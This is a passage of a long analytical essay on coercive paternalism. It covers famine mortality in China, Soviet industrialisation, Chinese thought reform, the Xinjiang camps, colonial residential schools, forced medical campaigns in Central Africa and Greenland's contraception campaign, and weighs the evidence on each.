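Much of the disagreement is about what was ordinary. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand removes about 2 million deaths from a three-year total:

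650 million × 0.001 × 3 ≈ 2 million

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter's normal death rate of ten per thousand was implausibly low for so poor a country. Researchers also differ over how many deaths went unregistered and whether to start counting in 1958 or 1959. Coale's low figure stays close to the official registration data. Dikötter drew on party archives that earlier demographers could not see, and he included people officials beat to death. Even at the lowest estimate, no other known famine has killed more people.

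### Why the food did not reach the hungry

The 1959 harvest was large enough to feed the country. Meng and colleagues calculated that after the state took its share, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed about 800 to stay alive and about 1,870 for heavy work and healthy children. People starved because the remaining food was in the wrong places.

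They studied 19 provinces, which held 77% of the population. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, they estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population. In ordinary years, death rates had no clear relation to how much grain a province grew per head, but during the famine, provinces that grew more per head had higher death rates. Data from 511 counties showed a similar pattern. For the counties, they measured the famine's severity by how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990, because officials had no reason to falsify those figures.

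Their explanation is that the state fixed quotas in advance and took proportionally more from productive areas. They illustrated it with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. Harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20% lower in the other. Planners divide the expected harvest equally, allotting 134 tons to each place, and take the same quota every year.

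| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Average harvest planners expect | 240 | 163 |
| Quota taken every year | 106 | 29 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

In a bad year, people on the better farmland go hungry because their land loses more grain than the planners allowed for. If the planners had waited to see the harvest, they could have given each place 112 tons and nobody would have starved.

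In China, planners based the quotas on output from two or more years earlier. Meng and colleagues projected that output forward to estimate what planners expected, then compared the gap between expected and actual output with each province's death rate. They concluded that the rigid quotas account for 32–43% of famine deaths, depending on which other factors the calculation includes. They call this estimate crude, and other causes could account for the remaining deaths.

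This changes the usual account, in which false reports led directly to excessive quotas. Exaggeration made things worse, but the quotas could have caused a famine even if every official had been honest. There was also a reason to fix quotas, since local leaders both overstated and understated their harvests, and a fixed quota gave them less reason to do either. The government was slow to learn how much food people had, and it punished Peng when he offered faster information.

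Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked for the cause of China's Great Leap famine in officials' careers. They compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, explains that full members had little prospect of rising further because veterans of the revolution filled the Politburo, the small body at the top. Alternates could still hope for promotion to full membership, so they had more to gain from zeal. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They said that rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

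These figures are now in serious doubt. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors, including wrongly compiled indicators, that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found a difference in procurement three times as large as the average difference. But the journal listed that paper among those that discuss the errors in the first article, so it is not independent confirmation. Meng and colleagues found that several measures of political zeal added almost nothing to their explanation of which provinces suffered most, though one of those measures came from Kung and Chen's data. Ambition plausibly made officials take more grain, but nobody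 has reliably measured how much it mattered.

### From famous cases to a sample

Discussions of vanguard parties usually include the Soviet Union and China because so many people died there. A failure rate based on those two countries would therefore be biased toward the worst cases. Tanzania's ruling party, for example, moved millions of peasants into planned villages in the 1970s with far fewer deaths.

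Kim (2018), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, examined a much larger set of countries from 1955 to 2004 and found that revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to start a genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents). He suggests that they are more committed to transforming society, more tolerant of risk, and more inclined to think violence appropriate and effective. They also tend to command disciplined organisations built during the struggle for power.

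The finding that revolutionary leaders are more likely to start campaigns of mass killing supports the suspicion that leaders who want to remake society are dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate how often vanguard rule fails. Such campaigns are rare, so any estimate rests on few cases. The absolute risk can also be low even when the relative risk is high. If the yearly chance were 1% for ordinary leaders and 3% for revolutionaries (invented figures), revolutionaries would still start no such campaign in 97 years out of 100. Not all revolutionaries claim to know the workers' true interests, and starving people through bad planning is different from setting out to kill them. The sample also begins in 1955, so it leaves out Stalin.

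Other scholars dispute the role of ideology. In *Genocidal Consolidation*, van der Maat observes that in roughly 40% of episodes of mass violence, including those in Cambodia and Rwanda, the victims lived in areas the government already controlled securely, so the killing did not serve to defeat guerrillas. Researchers have often attributed these cases to the leaders' beliefs, but he attributes them to rivalry within the ruling elite. If he is right, some killings that look ideological were part of a struggle for power. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because revolutions tend to produce both insecure new elites and committed ideologues.

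### Did it pay off?

Defenders of Soviet rule point to industrialisation. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 the share of the labour force in farming fell from 74% to 54% and output per head rose by 80%. *Was Stalin necessary for Russian industrialization* (Blattman, 2013) quotes a summary of the defenders' argument that Stalin's policies were excessively brutal but built an economy strong enough to sustain the war of 1941–45.

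The economic historian Robert Allen made the most careful case for Soviet planning in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argued that heavy investment in industry drew underemployed people off the land and made the country grow faster than most poor countries. He also simulated a Soviet economy that kept the investment plans but left peasants on their own farms, and found that it would have grown almost as fast, so even on his account, forcing peasants into collectives added little to growth.

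Cheremukhin and colleagues (2013) were harsher in the full paper they published under the same title. They used a standard growth model to estimate the barriers that held the economy back, such as obstacles to moving from farms to factories, and to calculate how Stalin's changes to those barriers affected people's welfare. The changes brought a loss equal to 24% of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and a gain of 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 ended up 1% worse off over a lifetime, without counting political repression. Cheremukhin and colleagues have since answered the question in their title with a definite no.

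The timing of these gains matters for the comparison test. A peasant who was forty in 1928 lived through all of the bad years and few of the good ones, and people who starved in 1933 saw none of the good ones. The people who benefited were mostly born later. Even if making one generation suffer for the next can be defended, it is not acting for the good of the people overridden, which is what the party claimed to be doing.

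A better argument for Stalin's industrialization is that it helped the Soviet Union win the Second World War. An economist writing in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series credited planning with breaking up industrial monopolies, and called the steel complex at Magnitogorsk, deep in the interior, a "priceless asset" in the war. A German victory would have been catastrophic for the same peasants and workers, so if Stalin's industry was necessary to prevent it, many of them were better off for it. But this argument supports building steelworks far from the border, and doesn't show that the state also had to force people into collective farms. One country's rapid growth under a dictator is also weak evidence about growth under autocrats in general.

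The best defence of party rule in China is its health record. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared China's death rate in the 1980s, about 7 per thousand, with India's, about 12. In India's population of roughly 780 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, ordinary poverty in India caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. India had avoided famine since independence, which Sen attributes largely to elections and a free press, but these had done less to reduce everyday malnutrition and disease.

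The comparison between China and India shows that respecting people's votes does not guarantee that they live longer, but it is a weaker argument for overriding them. China reduced its death rate largely through basic health care, public hygiene and wider access to food. There is little sign that peasants had to be forced to accept clinics, although they did resist losing their land and grain. The Indian state of Kerala, where voters could remove their government, also achieved far lower mortality than the rest of India by investing in schools and health care.

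## Attempts to change what people want

A party that overrules people's wishes has to keep overruling them, as Stalin's did with the peasants who left the collective farms in 1930. It doesn't have to do this if people come to want what it wants. Marxist parties also believed that the old society had given people bad wishes, so leaving those wishes alone seemed to them like leaving an illness untreated. Changing people's wishes also helps a ruler seem right. If a party says that workers will support it once they understand their interests, workers who come to support it seem to confirm this, whatever changed their minds.

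The Chinese Communists also had a practical reason for trying to change how people thought. The American psychologist Schein (1960) explains in *Brainwashing* that their guerrilla armies depended on peasants for food and would have lost any district that stopped feeding them. Orthodox Marxism held that only industrial workers could have the right class outlook, and China had few of those. Mao's party therefore judged people's class by their ideas instead of predicting their ideas from their class. A landlord's son could become a good Communist by learning to think like one, but nobody could use his background as an excuse for failing to learn.

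### The New Soviet Man

Early Soviet leaders expected socialism to produce a better kind of human being. Leon Trotsky predicted in *Literature and Revolution* (1924) that the average person would rise to the level of an Aristotle, a Goethe or a Marx. The state began with children. Schools taught them atheism and loyalty, and they moved from the Young Pioneers to the Komsomol, the party's youth league. The educator Anton Makarenko ran colonies for homeless and delinquent children on the principle that the group should correct its own members.

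Adults were supposed to change through work and criticism. In the early 1930s the Soviet secret police used convicts to dig a canal from the White Sea to the Baltic, and propagandists said the labour was "reforging" them into honest citizens. About 12,000 people died, according to official records. Party members went through periodic purges in which they recounted their lives to a meeting, answered accusations and admitted faults. Those who failed to satisfy the meeting were expelled.

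The Soviet census of January 1937 gave a rare measure of how well nearly twenty years of atheist propaganda had worked, because officials asked people aged 16 and over whether they were religious. More than half of those who answered said they were, though saying so could be dangerous. Stalin suppressed the census and had several of its organisers arrested.

Schein contrasts the Soviet and Chinese police. Soviet interrogators usually isolated a prisoner and extracted a confession to justify a public trial, after which the state got rid of him. The Chinese police treated confession as one step in reforming a prisoner and put him in a cell with others who had already made progress.

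### Thought reform in China

In a 1942 speech, Mao compared correcting a comrade's errors to removing an appendix, since both were meant to save the patient. After 1949 his party applied the idea to the whole population and called it "thought reform". In villages, factories and schools, people met in study groups of ten or twelve. Each member wrote an autobiography, which the others searched for reactionary tendencies. Members could question the official view, but the others then had to defend it until everyone agreed. In 1951 the government extended the campaign to universities, where distinguished professors denounced their own careers in front of their students, and one law professor promised to be his students' pupil.

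Westerners learnt of this through the word "brainwashing", which the American journalist Edward Hunter translated from a Chinese colloquialism. The word suggested a secret science of mind control. An anonymous reviewer in the CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* found no evidence that scientists had played a significant part in designing the methods, which grew out of party practice and police work.

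The best accounts come from two sets of interviews. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners, 13 of them missionaries, and 15 Chinese intellectuals over seventeen months in Hong Kong in 1954–55 for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He usually met the Westerners within days of their release from prison and spent 15 to 20 hours with each. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports interviews with 15 people three to five years after they had returned to the United States. The researchers chose people who had experienced the process at full intensity and had either changed or resisted, and they warned that the group was not representative.

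Lifton divided prison thought reform into a dozen steps, which overlapped in practice. The main ones, with details from Schein, went like this:

1. The prisoner lost his identity. Cellmates and interrogators told him that he was a spy, and took "I am a doctor" as a sign of resistance. He had a number instead of a name and needed permission for everything he did. If guards had chained his hands behind his back, he relied on his cellmates to feed him.
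2. He came to feel guilty. The government was infallible and had arrested him, so he must have done something. Cellmates held him to his own ideals, and might call a man selfish for taking up too much room in his sleep.
3. He betrayed others. Denouncing friends and colleagues cut him off from the life he might have gone back to.
4. He reached a breaking point. Some prisoners attempted suicide, and others heard voices or imagined that their consul had come.
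5. His captors suddenly became kind. On Christmas Day one priest found a sunlit room, cigarettes, tea and a judge who seemed as good to him as his own mother. The judge still wanted a confession, but now the priest wanted to help him get it.
6. He confessed, often inventing crimes at first. The authorities rejected the inventions, because they wanted him to see his real actions as criminal. Innocent letters about a trip through farmland, for instance, became economic intelligence for the Americans.
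7. He re-examined his whole life from "the people's standpoint". A missionary learned to see his work in China as un-Christian, a failure by the standards he cared about most.

When the authorities accepted a confession, they usually sentenced the prisoner to about as long as he had already served and expelled him from China. Lifton compared the early stages to putting a sane man in a hospital for the criminally insane, where the staff treat his claim of innocence as a delusion. The prisoner likewise had no way to refute the accusation, and his cellmates pressed it on him day and night.

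### What remained after release

Some of the Americans were still confessing when they crossed into Hong Kong. "We are grateful for such light sentences," said one, although there was no evidence that any of them had worked for the American government. Schein thought perhaps no more than 50 Westerners had gone through the full process, and that few of them came out as Communists.

Lifton judged that only one of the 25 Westerners he studied, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was a truly successful convert. He had heard of one or two others among scores of released prisoners. He visited many of his subjects three or four years later and found most of them more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. Lasting effects included a fear of total control and a sense of guilt. Many also said the experience had made them stronger and more sensitive to other people, which Lifton attributed to surviving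 an ordeal.

Schein found more variety among the Americans who had seemed influenced when they were released. Several could no longer understand how they had believed what they said. Others wavered for years between the two sides. A few went on believing that they were guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, and some were grateful for the chance to reform themselves. Among American prisoners of the Korean War, who went through a milder version, he found much collaboration but virtually no ideological conversion. Most had cooperated to survive.

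These samples cannot show how thought reform worked on the Chinese population. Lifton's 15 Chinese subjects had all fled to Hong Kong, so he called them thought reform failures, and people who had been won over had less reason to leave. Visitors to China were struck by how alike everyone spoke and acted, but when Mao invited criticism in 1957, there was so much that Schein doubted whether the new beliefs went deep. The party seems to have had doubts as well. According to *Mao's Cultural War*, an article on the origins of the Cultural Revolution, Mao grew more distrustful of intellectuals after the late 1950s, even though they had already been through years of remoulding.

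### Measuring smaller changes

Surveys have since found that communist rule did change people's attitudes, though much less than its leaders had promised. Germany's division was close to an experiment, because the occupying armies, not the inhabitants, decided who would live under communism. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) used surveys that asked who should provide for groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even allowing for their economic circumstances. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. It was narrowing, and the economists calculated that it would take one to two generations to close.

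That forecast now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more and more slowly. It also reports that people born after 1990 seemed to have picked up their parents' views.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* points out that it could come from indoctrination or from getting used to a state that does a great deal. The economists Becker, Mergele and Woessmann argued in 2020 that the two halves of Germany already differed before the war, for example in the size of their working class, and that millions of people moved west before the Berlin Wall went up. Some of the gap may therefore predate the regime or reflect who stayed.

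In *Communism's Shadow*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2017) studied the post-communist countries and separated the effect of living in one today from the effect of having lived through communism. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's notice of the book, they concluded that in most cases the longer people had lived under communism, the less they supported democracy and the more they supported state welfare. The exception was gender equality, which these regimes had also preached.

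Some of the clearest evidence about deliberate persuasion comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new school textbooks, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' ideology. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old books and some the new. To separate the effect of the books from other changes, they compared the difference between successive year groups in provinces that had switched with the same difference in provinces that had not. If, to use invented figures, approval of the government rose by six points between two year groups where the books changed and by four points where they did not, the books would account for two points of the rise.

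The new curriculum often shifted students' attitudes in the direction the government wanted, including giving them a better opinion of how China is governed. The evidence that it changed behaviour was mixed. The students studied were all at one elite university and had done well in exams on the new material, so other young people may have absorbed less of it.

A state can evidently shift opinions about welfare or government, and some of the shift can outlast the state. But no survey has found anything like the New Soviet Man, the new kind of person Soviet communism aimed to create. An East German pensioner who thinks the state should look after the sick, for example, has much the same opinion as many Scandinavians.

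### The camps in Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese government held Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang, in the far west, in what it called vocational education and training centres. Outside researchers commonly put the number held at about a million. In a white paper of August 2019 the government said the trainees had been influenced by terrorism or extremism, and that it was saving them by teaching them Chinese, law, job skills and "deradicalisation". It also claimed to be protecting the public, so its stated reasons were mixed. In December 2019 a regional leader announced that all the trainees had "graduated".

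The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked 2017 directive that instructed staff to prevent escapes, encourage repentance and confession, and give trainees points for their ideological transformation. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated.

The United Nations human rights office published its assessment in August 2022, after interviewing 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. It found that the government had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale, that allegations of torture and ill-treatment were credible, and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Some former detainees said that guards had told them to speak well of the centre when foreigners or relatives visited. China rejected the assessment as disinformation. Two years later the office said that many of the problematic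 laws and policies were still in place.

The 40 witnesses were not a random sample, and most Uyghurs cannot safely tell an outsider what they think. But the office's findings did not depend on how many trainees were later grateful, because people who could not leave had not enrolled voluntarily.

### When later approval counts

Even if every trainee sincerely approved of a centre that exists to make people approve of it, the centre might have produced that approval. This is a problem for the later-endorsement test, which judges an intervention by whether people later approve of it. The better a state becomes at changing what people want, the weaker their approval is as evidence that it should have done so.

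Much depends on who is answering. In an illustrative calculation, an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme was good for the people it treated, and she asks one person from each of two groups.

| Who answers | Chance of approving if the programme was good | Chance of approving if it was bad | Her estimate after approval | Her estimate after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treated person still under the state's control | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
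| An untreated person who is free to speak | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

Someone judging such a programme can learn almost nothing from a treated person's approval, since the programme may have produced it. His disapproval is much more informative because he has kept to it despite everything the programme did to change his mind.

People's approval of attempts to change them is better evidence once they have left and have nothing to fear. The prisoners Lifton and Schein studied mostly lost their gratitude once they were home. The possibility of leaving can also weaken the treatment. From 1962 West Germany could buy political prisoners out of the East, and *Confessing in the GDR*, a study of East German interrogation, notes that trying to re-educate prisoners could be pointless when they had this in mind. But people who leave are not a fair sample, since those who hated the treatment most have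 the strongest reason to go.

Free access to information also matters, because a person who has heard only one side cannot tell whether the other would have persuaded her. The Americans who remained grateful after years at home, among people who mostly thought them dupes, pass both tests. Their approval should count for something, but there are only a handful of them, and their approval concerns what they made of the experience. Like Dax Cowart, a former prisoner can be glad of how things turned out and still think that nobody should have forced him.

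People whom the programme has not influenced can say whether they would want it. When a programme is introduced in stages, as the Chinese textbooks were, the people it has not yet reached are easy to identify, but it may have influenced them indirectly. East Germans born after reunification, for example, never lived under communism but seem to have learnt some of its attitudes at home.

As a defender of re-education might point out, landlords, priests and parents had often shaped people's earlier wishes too, so an investigator should not simply defer to those wishes either. But if both the old and new wishes are products of pressure, the new ones are not proof that the change was an improvement. Better evidence would come from people who have lived under both influences and can now speak freely about each. Most of the Westerners Lifton studied fitted that description, and they rejected what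 their captors had taught them.

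## Colonial rule and forced assimilation as guardianship

The Communist parties that practised thought reform believed that adults had learnt the wrong ideas, whereas colonial governments claimed that whole peoples were still like children. Defenders of empire made the same wager that Dworkin attributes to parents, that the people they overruled would later approve, but they made it about millions of adults. They promised to withdraw once those peoples had matured.

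### Mill's exception and Lugard's mandate

In the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children and "backward" societies from his principle of liberty, likening such societies to people under age. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. He thought that until they could learn from free discussion, the best they could hope for was to obey a ruler like Charlemagne or the Mughal emperor Akbar. Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

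Mill did make demands of the despot. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he allowed such peoples no national rights except the right to treatment that would, "at the earliest possible period", fit them to become a nation. A ruler therefore had to succeed quickly, but neither passage names anyone who could tell him that he had failed.

Frederick Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria, gave the idea its best-known colonial form in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922). He quoted on the title page the covenant of the new League of Nations, which called the welfare of "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" a sacred trust. The Spectator (1922) explained the title as meaning that Britain held one mandate in the interest of the peoples it governed and another on behalf of civilisation, to supply it with the products of the tropics. Lugard admitted that Europeans had not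 gone to Africa "from motives of pure philanthropy". Even if he was sincere about guardianship, then, by his own account colonial rule also served European interests.

### Who decides when the ward has grown up

The law sets the age at which an ordinary guardianship ends, and a court can remove a guardian who abuses the position. Colonial guardianship had no set end date, and colonial governments judged for themselves when their wards were mature. Lugard described the typical African as "lacking in self-control, discipline, and foresight". He wrote, 38 years before Nigeria became independent, that complete independence was "not as yet visible on the horizon of time".

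A guardian who profits from a ward's property has a reason to judge the ward immature. South Africa took over South West Africa in 1920 as a "sacred trust" under a League of Nations mandate. It stayed until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, 19 years after the International Court of Justice advised that its presence was illegal.

A Canadian law of 1857 allowed an Indian man to become a full citizen if examiners found him literate in English or French, free of debt and of good character. In return he gave up his legal status as an Indian. By 1876 only one man had done so, and it seems that few people wanted citizenship on those terms. In 1920 Parliament allowed the government to impose the change on men who had not applied.

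In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It rejected readiness as a condition for independence, rather than appointing a neutral examiner to decide which colonies were ready.

### Residential schools in Canada and the United States

Guardians who thought Indigenous adults could not be reformed turned to their children. In 1879 an American army officer, Richard Henry Pratt, opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania. He later summed up his purpose as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Canada began funding similar schools in 1883 and left churches to run them. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told Parliament that a child who went to school on the reserve and lived with his parents would be "simply a savage who can read and write".

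Officials said pupils would learn English or French and a trade, and could then earn a living in the wider society. They also hoped that assimilated Indians would no longer need government support or have claims under treaties.

Many Indigenous parents wanted schools, and treaties that Canada signed in the 1870s promised them teachers on the reserves. But they resisted sending their children away, sometimes for years, to places where staff punished them for speaking their own languages. Officials saw the parents' influence as the problem the schools had to solve, and by that reasoning a mother's refusal to give up her child was a reason to take the child away.

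In 1893 the US Congress let officials withhold rations from families who kept their children out of school. In 1895 the army held 19 Hopi men on Alcatraz Island, partly because they had refused to send their children to school. Canada changed its law in 1920 so that officials could compel any First Nations child to attend a residential school. Parents who refused risked fines or jail, and police brought back children who ran away.

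The Canadian government learnt early how dangerous the schools were. Peter Bryce, its chief medical officer for Indian affairs, collected reports on 1,537 past and present pupils of schools on the Prairies and found in 1907 that nearly a quarter were dead, most of them from tuberculosis. The government did not carry out most of the reforms he proposed. In 1922, after it had retired him, he published his account as *The Story of a National Crime*.

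The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, a public inquiry that reported in 2015, called the policy cultural genocide. It estimated that at least 150,000 children had attended the schools, and it identified about 3,200 deaths. The records omitted the child's name in nearly a third of these cases and the cause of death in about half. Researchers have since raised the count of deaths above 4,000. In the early 1940s pupils died at nearly five times the rate of other school-age children in Canada. By early 2015 former pupils had filed almost 38,000 claims for serious physical or sexual abuse.

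American inquiries reached similar conclusions. The Meriam Report, which a private institute wrote for the government in 1928, called the care of children in boarding schools "grossly inadequate" and found that schools spent about eleven cents a day on each child's food. In 2024 the Department of the Interior confirmed at least 973 deaths at 417 federal or federally supported schools between 1819 and 1969. Later that year the Washington Post counted 3,104 deaths. Neither figure can be complete, because many schools kept poor records or none.

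Canada began moving residential school pupils into ordinary provincial schools after the Second World War and ended its partnership with the churches in 1969. The next year, parents in Alberta occupied Blue Quills, a school the government meant to close, and won the right to run it. The last residential school closed in 1997. In the United States, the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 gave parents the legal right to refuse to send their children to off-reservation schools. A few of these schools still operate, and families choose whether to send their children. Canada's prime minister apologised in 2008, after former pupils had won a settlement in court, and the American president apologised in 2024.

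### What economists found, and what it leaves open

On some measures, the schools seem to have had the effects officials wanted. *The Long-Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (Donna Feir, 2016) used surveys of Indigenous people in Canada to study former pupils as adults. On average, attendance made them more likely to finish high school and have a job, and less likely to depend on government benefits. It also weakened their ties to their own culture, and they took part in traditional activities less often.

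Matthew Gregg's *The Long-Term Effects of American Indian Boarding Schools* (2018) found that reservations that had sent a larger share of their children to off-reservation schools in the early twentieth century now had more high school graduates, higher incomes and less poverty. They also had smaller families and more people who spoke only English. Reservations that sent many children may have differed from the start, so Gregg checked the result using distance to a school that later closed, since distance affected who went.

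Feir and Christopher Auld reported in 2021 that attendance made Canadian pupils taller as adults and more likely to have a healthy weight. These gains came mostly after the 1950s, when the government had tightened health rules and was choosing some pupils because they needed medical care. But a 2014 review by Amy Bombay, Kimberly Matheson and Hymie Anisman found more psychological distress among the children of former pupils than among other Indigenous people. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of the schools from that of poverty.

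These studies bear mainly on the own-aims test. They leave three gaps on the comparison test, where the alternative is what the parents wanted.

A survey of adults leaves out children who died. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 children die at a residential school and 60% of the survivors finish high school. Of 100 similar children who stay at home, 3 die and 50% of the survivors finish. The survey would show a gain of ten percentage points but miss the seven additional deaths.

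The studies also compare boarding school with what Indigenous children would otherwise have had, which was often a poorly funded day school or no school. Many parents had asked for a decent school near home, but too few children had one for anyone to know how well they would have done there.

Officials also chose the goals that the measures reflect. Pratt would have counted a family that spoke only English as a success, but a grandmother who could no longer talk to her grandchildren would not. Higher income is a real benefit, and some former pupils have said they valued their education. But parents could have wanted that benefit and still decided it was not worth losing a child for most of the year, and nobody let them make that decision.

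### Forced treatment for sleeping sickness

Medicine seems to offer the strongest case for colonial guardianship, since doctors may know things their patients do not. Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by the tsetse fly, is usually fatal without treatment. From 1921 to 1956, French military doctors led mobile teams that fought it across Cameroon and French Equatorial Africa. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, list concern for the sick among the campaigns' motives, along with fear of a labour shortage and scientific rivalry between empires.

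The teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that could include a spinal tap. Their early drug, atoxyl, contained arsenic and blinded up to a fifth of patients, partly or completely. French doctors kept using it for about a decade after other colonies had stopped, because it was cheap and convenient. Blindness usually set in some time after the injection, so the teams seldom had to face it. They later required everyone in a village to take Lomidine injections to prevent the disease. Doctors considered Lomidine too dangerous for Europeans, and researchers eventually showed that it did not prevent infection.

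Reported cases across Africa had fallen to a few thousand a year by the 1960s, so the campaigns may have partly achieved their aim. It is difficult to tell how much each measure contributed to the decline, because the teams also found and treated people who really were ill.

Lowes and Montero measured a harm that the doctors had not considered. They digitised 30 years of French military records to calculate the share of years in which the teams had visited each area, then matched the areas to modern health surveys. Their two outcomes were how many of nine standard vaccines a child under five had received and whether an adult refused a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV, which they took as a sign of mistrust in medicine.

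Comparing trust today between places the teams visited more and less often could mislead if the teams had avoided places that already distrusted them. Lowes and Montero therefore looked for something that affected the visits but had no other link to trust today, and chose how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet. Women soaked cassava near water, where tsetse flies live, and growing it left more bush standing, so officials saw more sleeping sickness in cassava-growing areas and sent more teams there.

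| Outcome | Average | Effect of 15 years of visits, simple comparison | Effect of 15 years of visits, using soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nine vaccines received | 53% | 5.8 points lower | about 12.5 points lower |
| Refusal of a free blood test | 4.8% | 5.4 points higher | 8.2 points higher |

The soil method's figure for vaccines is uncertain, with a margin of error from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 2. Its figure for blood tests is firmer, with a range of roughly 2 to 14 points.

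Cassava might affect health behaviour in some other way, but this can be checked in Cameroon, where Britain ruled a strip of territory after the First World War and ran no such campaigns. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, soil predicts vaccination and refusals on the French side but not on the British side. World Bank health projects also did worse in areas the campaigns visited heavily, while its other projects did not. In Cameroon and Gabon, exposure to the campaigns had no effect on trust in neighbours, police or local government, so the mistrust seems specific to medicine.

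Refusing a test is only an indirect measure of mistrust, and the vaccine data do not show how easily families could reach a clinic. The study also cannot separate the effects of force from those of the harmful drugs, because villagers were both examined at gunpoint and given drugs that could cause blindness. A compulsory campaign with a safe, effective drug might have caused less suspicion. Either way, people born after the campaign are now refusing medicine that would help them.

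### Contraception in Greenland

In 1953 Greenland ceased to be a colony and became part of Denmark, whose government kept running its health service until the end of 1991. Better health care had made the population grow fast. According to Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland ‘did not constitute genocide’* (2026), Danish authorities saw fewer births and smaller families as a way to improve living standards and health. Cost was also a factor. In 1970 the minister for Greenland told the Danish parliament that population growth had increased the effort needed to improve living conditions, and that the birth control campaign had helped to lower the birth rate.

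From 1966, doctors in Greenland fitted women and girls, some only 12, with intrauterine devices (coils). Many press reports say 4,500 women received them, but that number was originally a count of devices. Institut for Menneskerettigheder's *Spiralkampagne i Grønland udgør grov krænkelse af menneskerettighederne* (2022) cites a Danish radio podcast for the figure of 4,500 devices among some 9,000 women and girls of childbearing age by the 1970s. An official Danish-Greenlandic inquiry put the number who received coils or contraceptive injections by 1991 at 4,000 or more. Some of them wanted contraception, and nobody knows how many did not consent.

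*Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991*, the inquiry's report (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), shows how doctors could give women contraception without their consent even when no one had ordered them to disregard it. Danish courts of the period could treat a patient's failure to protest as agreement. A 1966 Danish law let doctors offer contraceptive advice to women who had not asked for it, on the assumption that the women were free to stay away. Its drafters had not considered young girls, or Greenlandic women who shared no language with a Danish doctor. Inger Platou was told she was having a minor operation and woke to find that she had a coil. She told Reuters, "We are very deferential to authority because we are colonial children".

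Until October 1973, doctors in Greenland needed a parent's consent to give contraception to girls under 18. Women described 54 cases to the inquiry in which doctors had given them contraception as minors by the end of 1972. In only 8 did they recall that they or their parents had agreed. People with a grievance were more likely to come forward, and the researchers did not interview parents, so 8 in 54 is not an estimate for the whole campaign. But the chief medical officer had demanded written parental consent, and the researchers found no such document in the archives, so either doctors never collected the forms or someone threw them away.

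Some women said the doctor refused their request for the pill because he doubted they could take it reliably. He was judging them as a guardian would, on a small scale, and he overrode their choice of method even though they agreed with him about avoiding pregnancy.

The chief medical officer also knew that the usual coil caused more side effects in young women who had never been pregnant, yet no rule required doctors to report side effects once the coil was in general use. Some women suffered heavy bleeding and serious infections, and some became infertile. *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* (Baker, 2026) quotes Naaja Nathanielsen, a Greenlandic member of the Danish parliament, as saying that many women today seek abortions instead of using contraception because of the trauma. Nobody has tested this claim as Lowes and Montero tested the effect of the injections,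 but if true, it would be the same kind of harm.

The birth rate fell, so the campaign met its immediate aim. For the comparison test, the alternative is a clinic that offered contraception and let patients decline. Women who wanted contraception would have had the same benefit, and girls like Naja Lyberth, who was 14 when a doctor fitted her coil, could have refused.

A panel that Greenland's government had appointed to examine the legal questions split during its work and published two reports in August 2026. Both found that contraception without valid consent had violated women's rights. The Los Angeles Times' *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls* (2026) describes their disagreement over genocide. One report concluded that there had been none. The other, the only one that Greenland's government accepted, left the question open because the panel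 had not examined related policies, such as the removal of children to Danish families.

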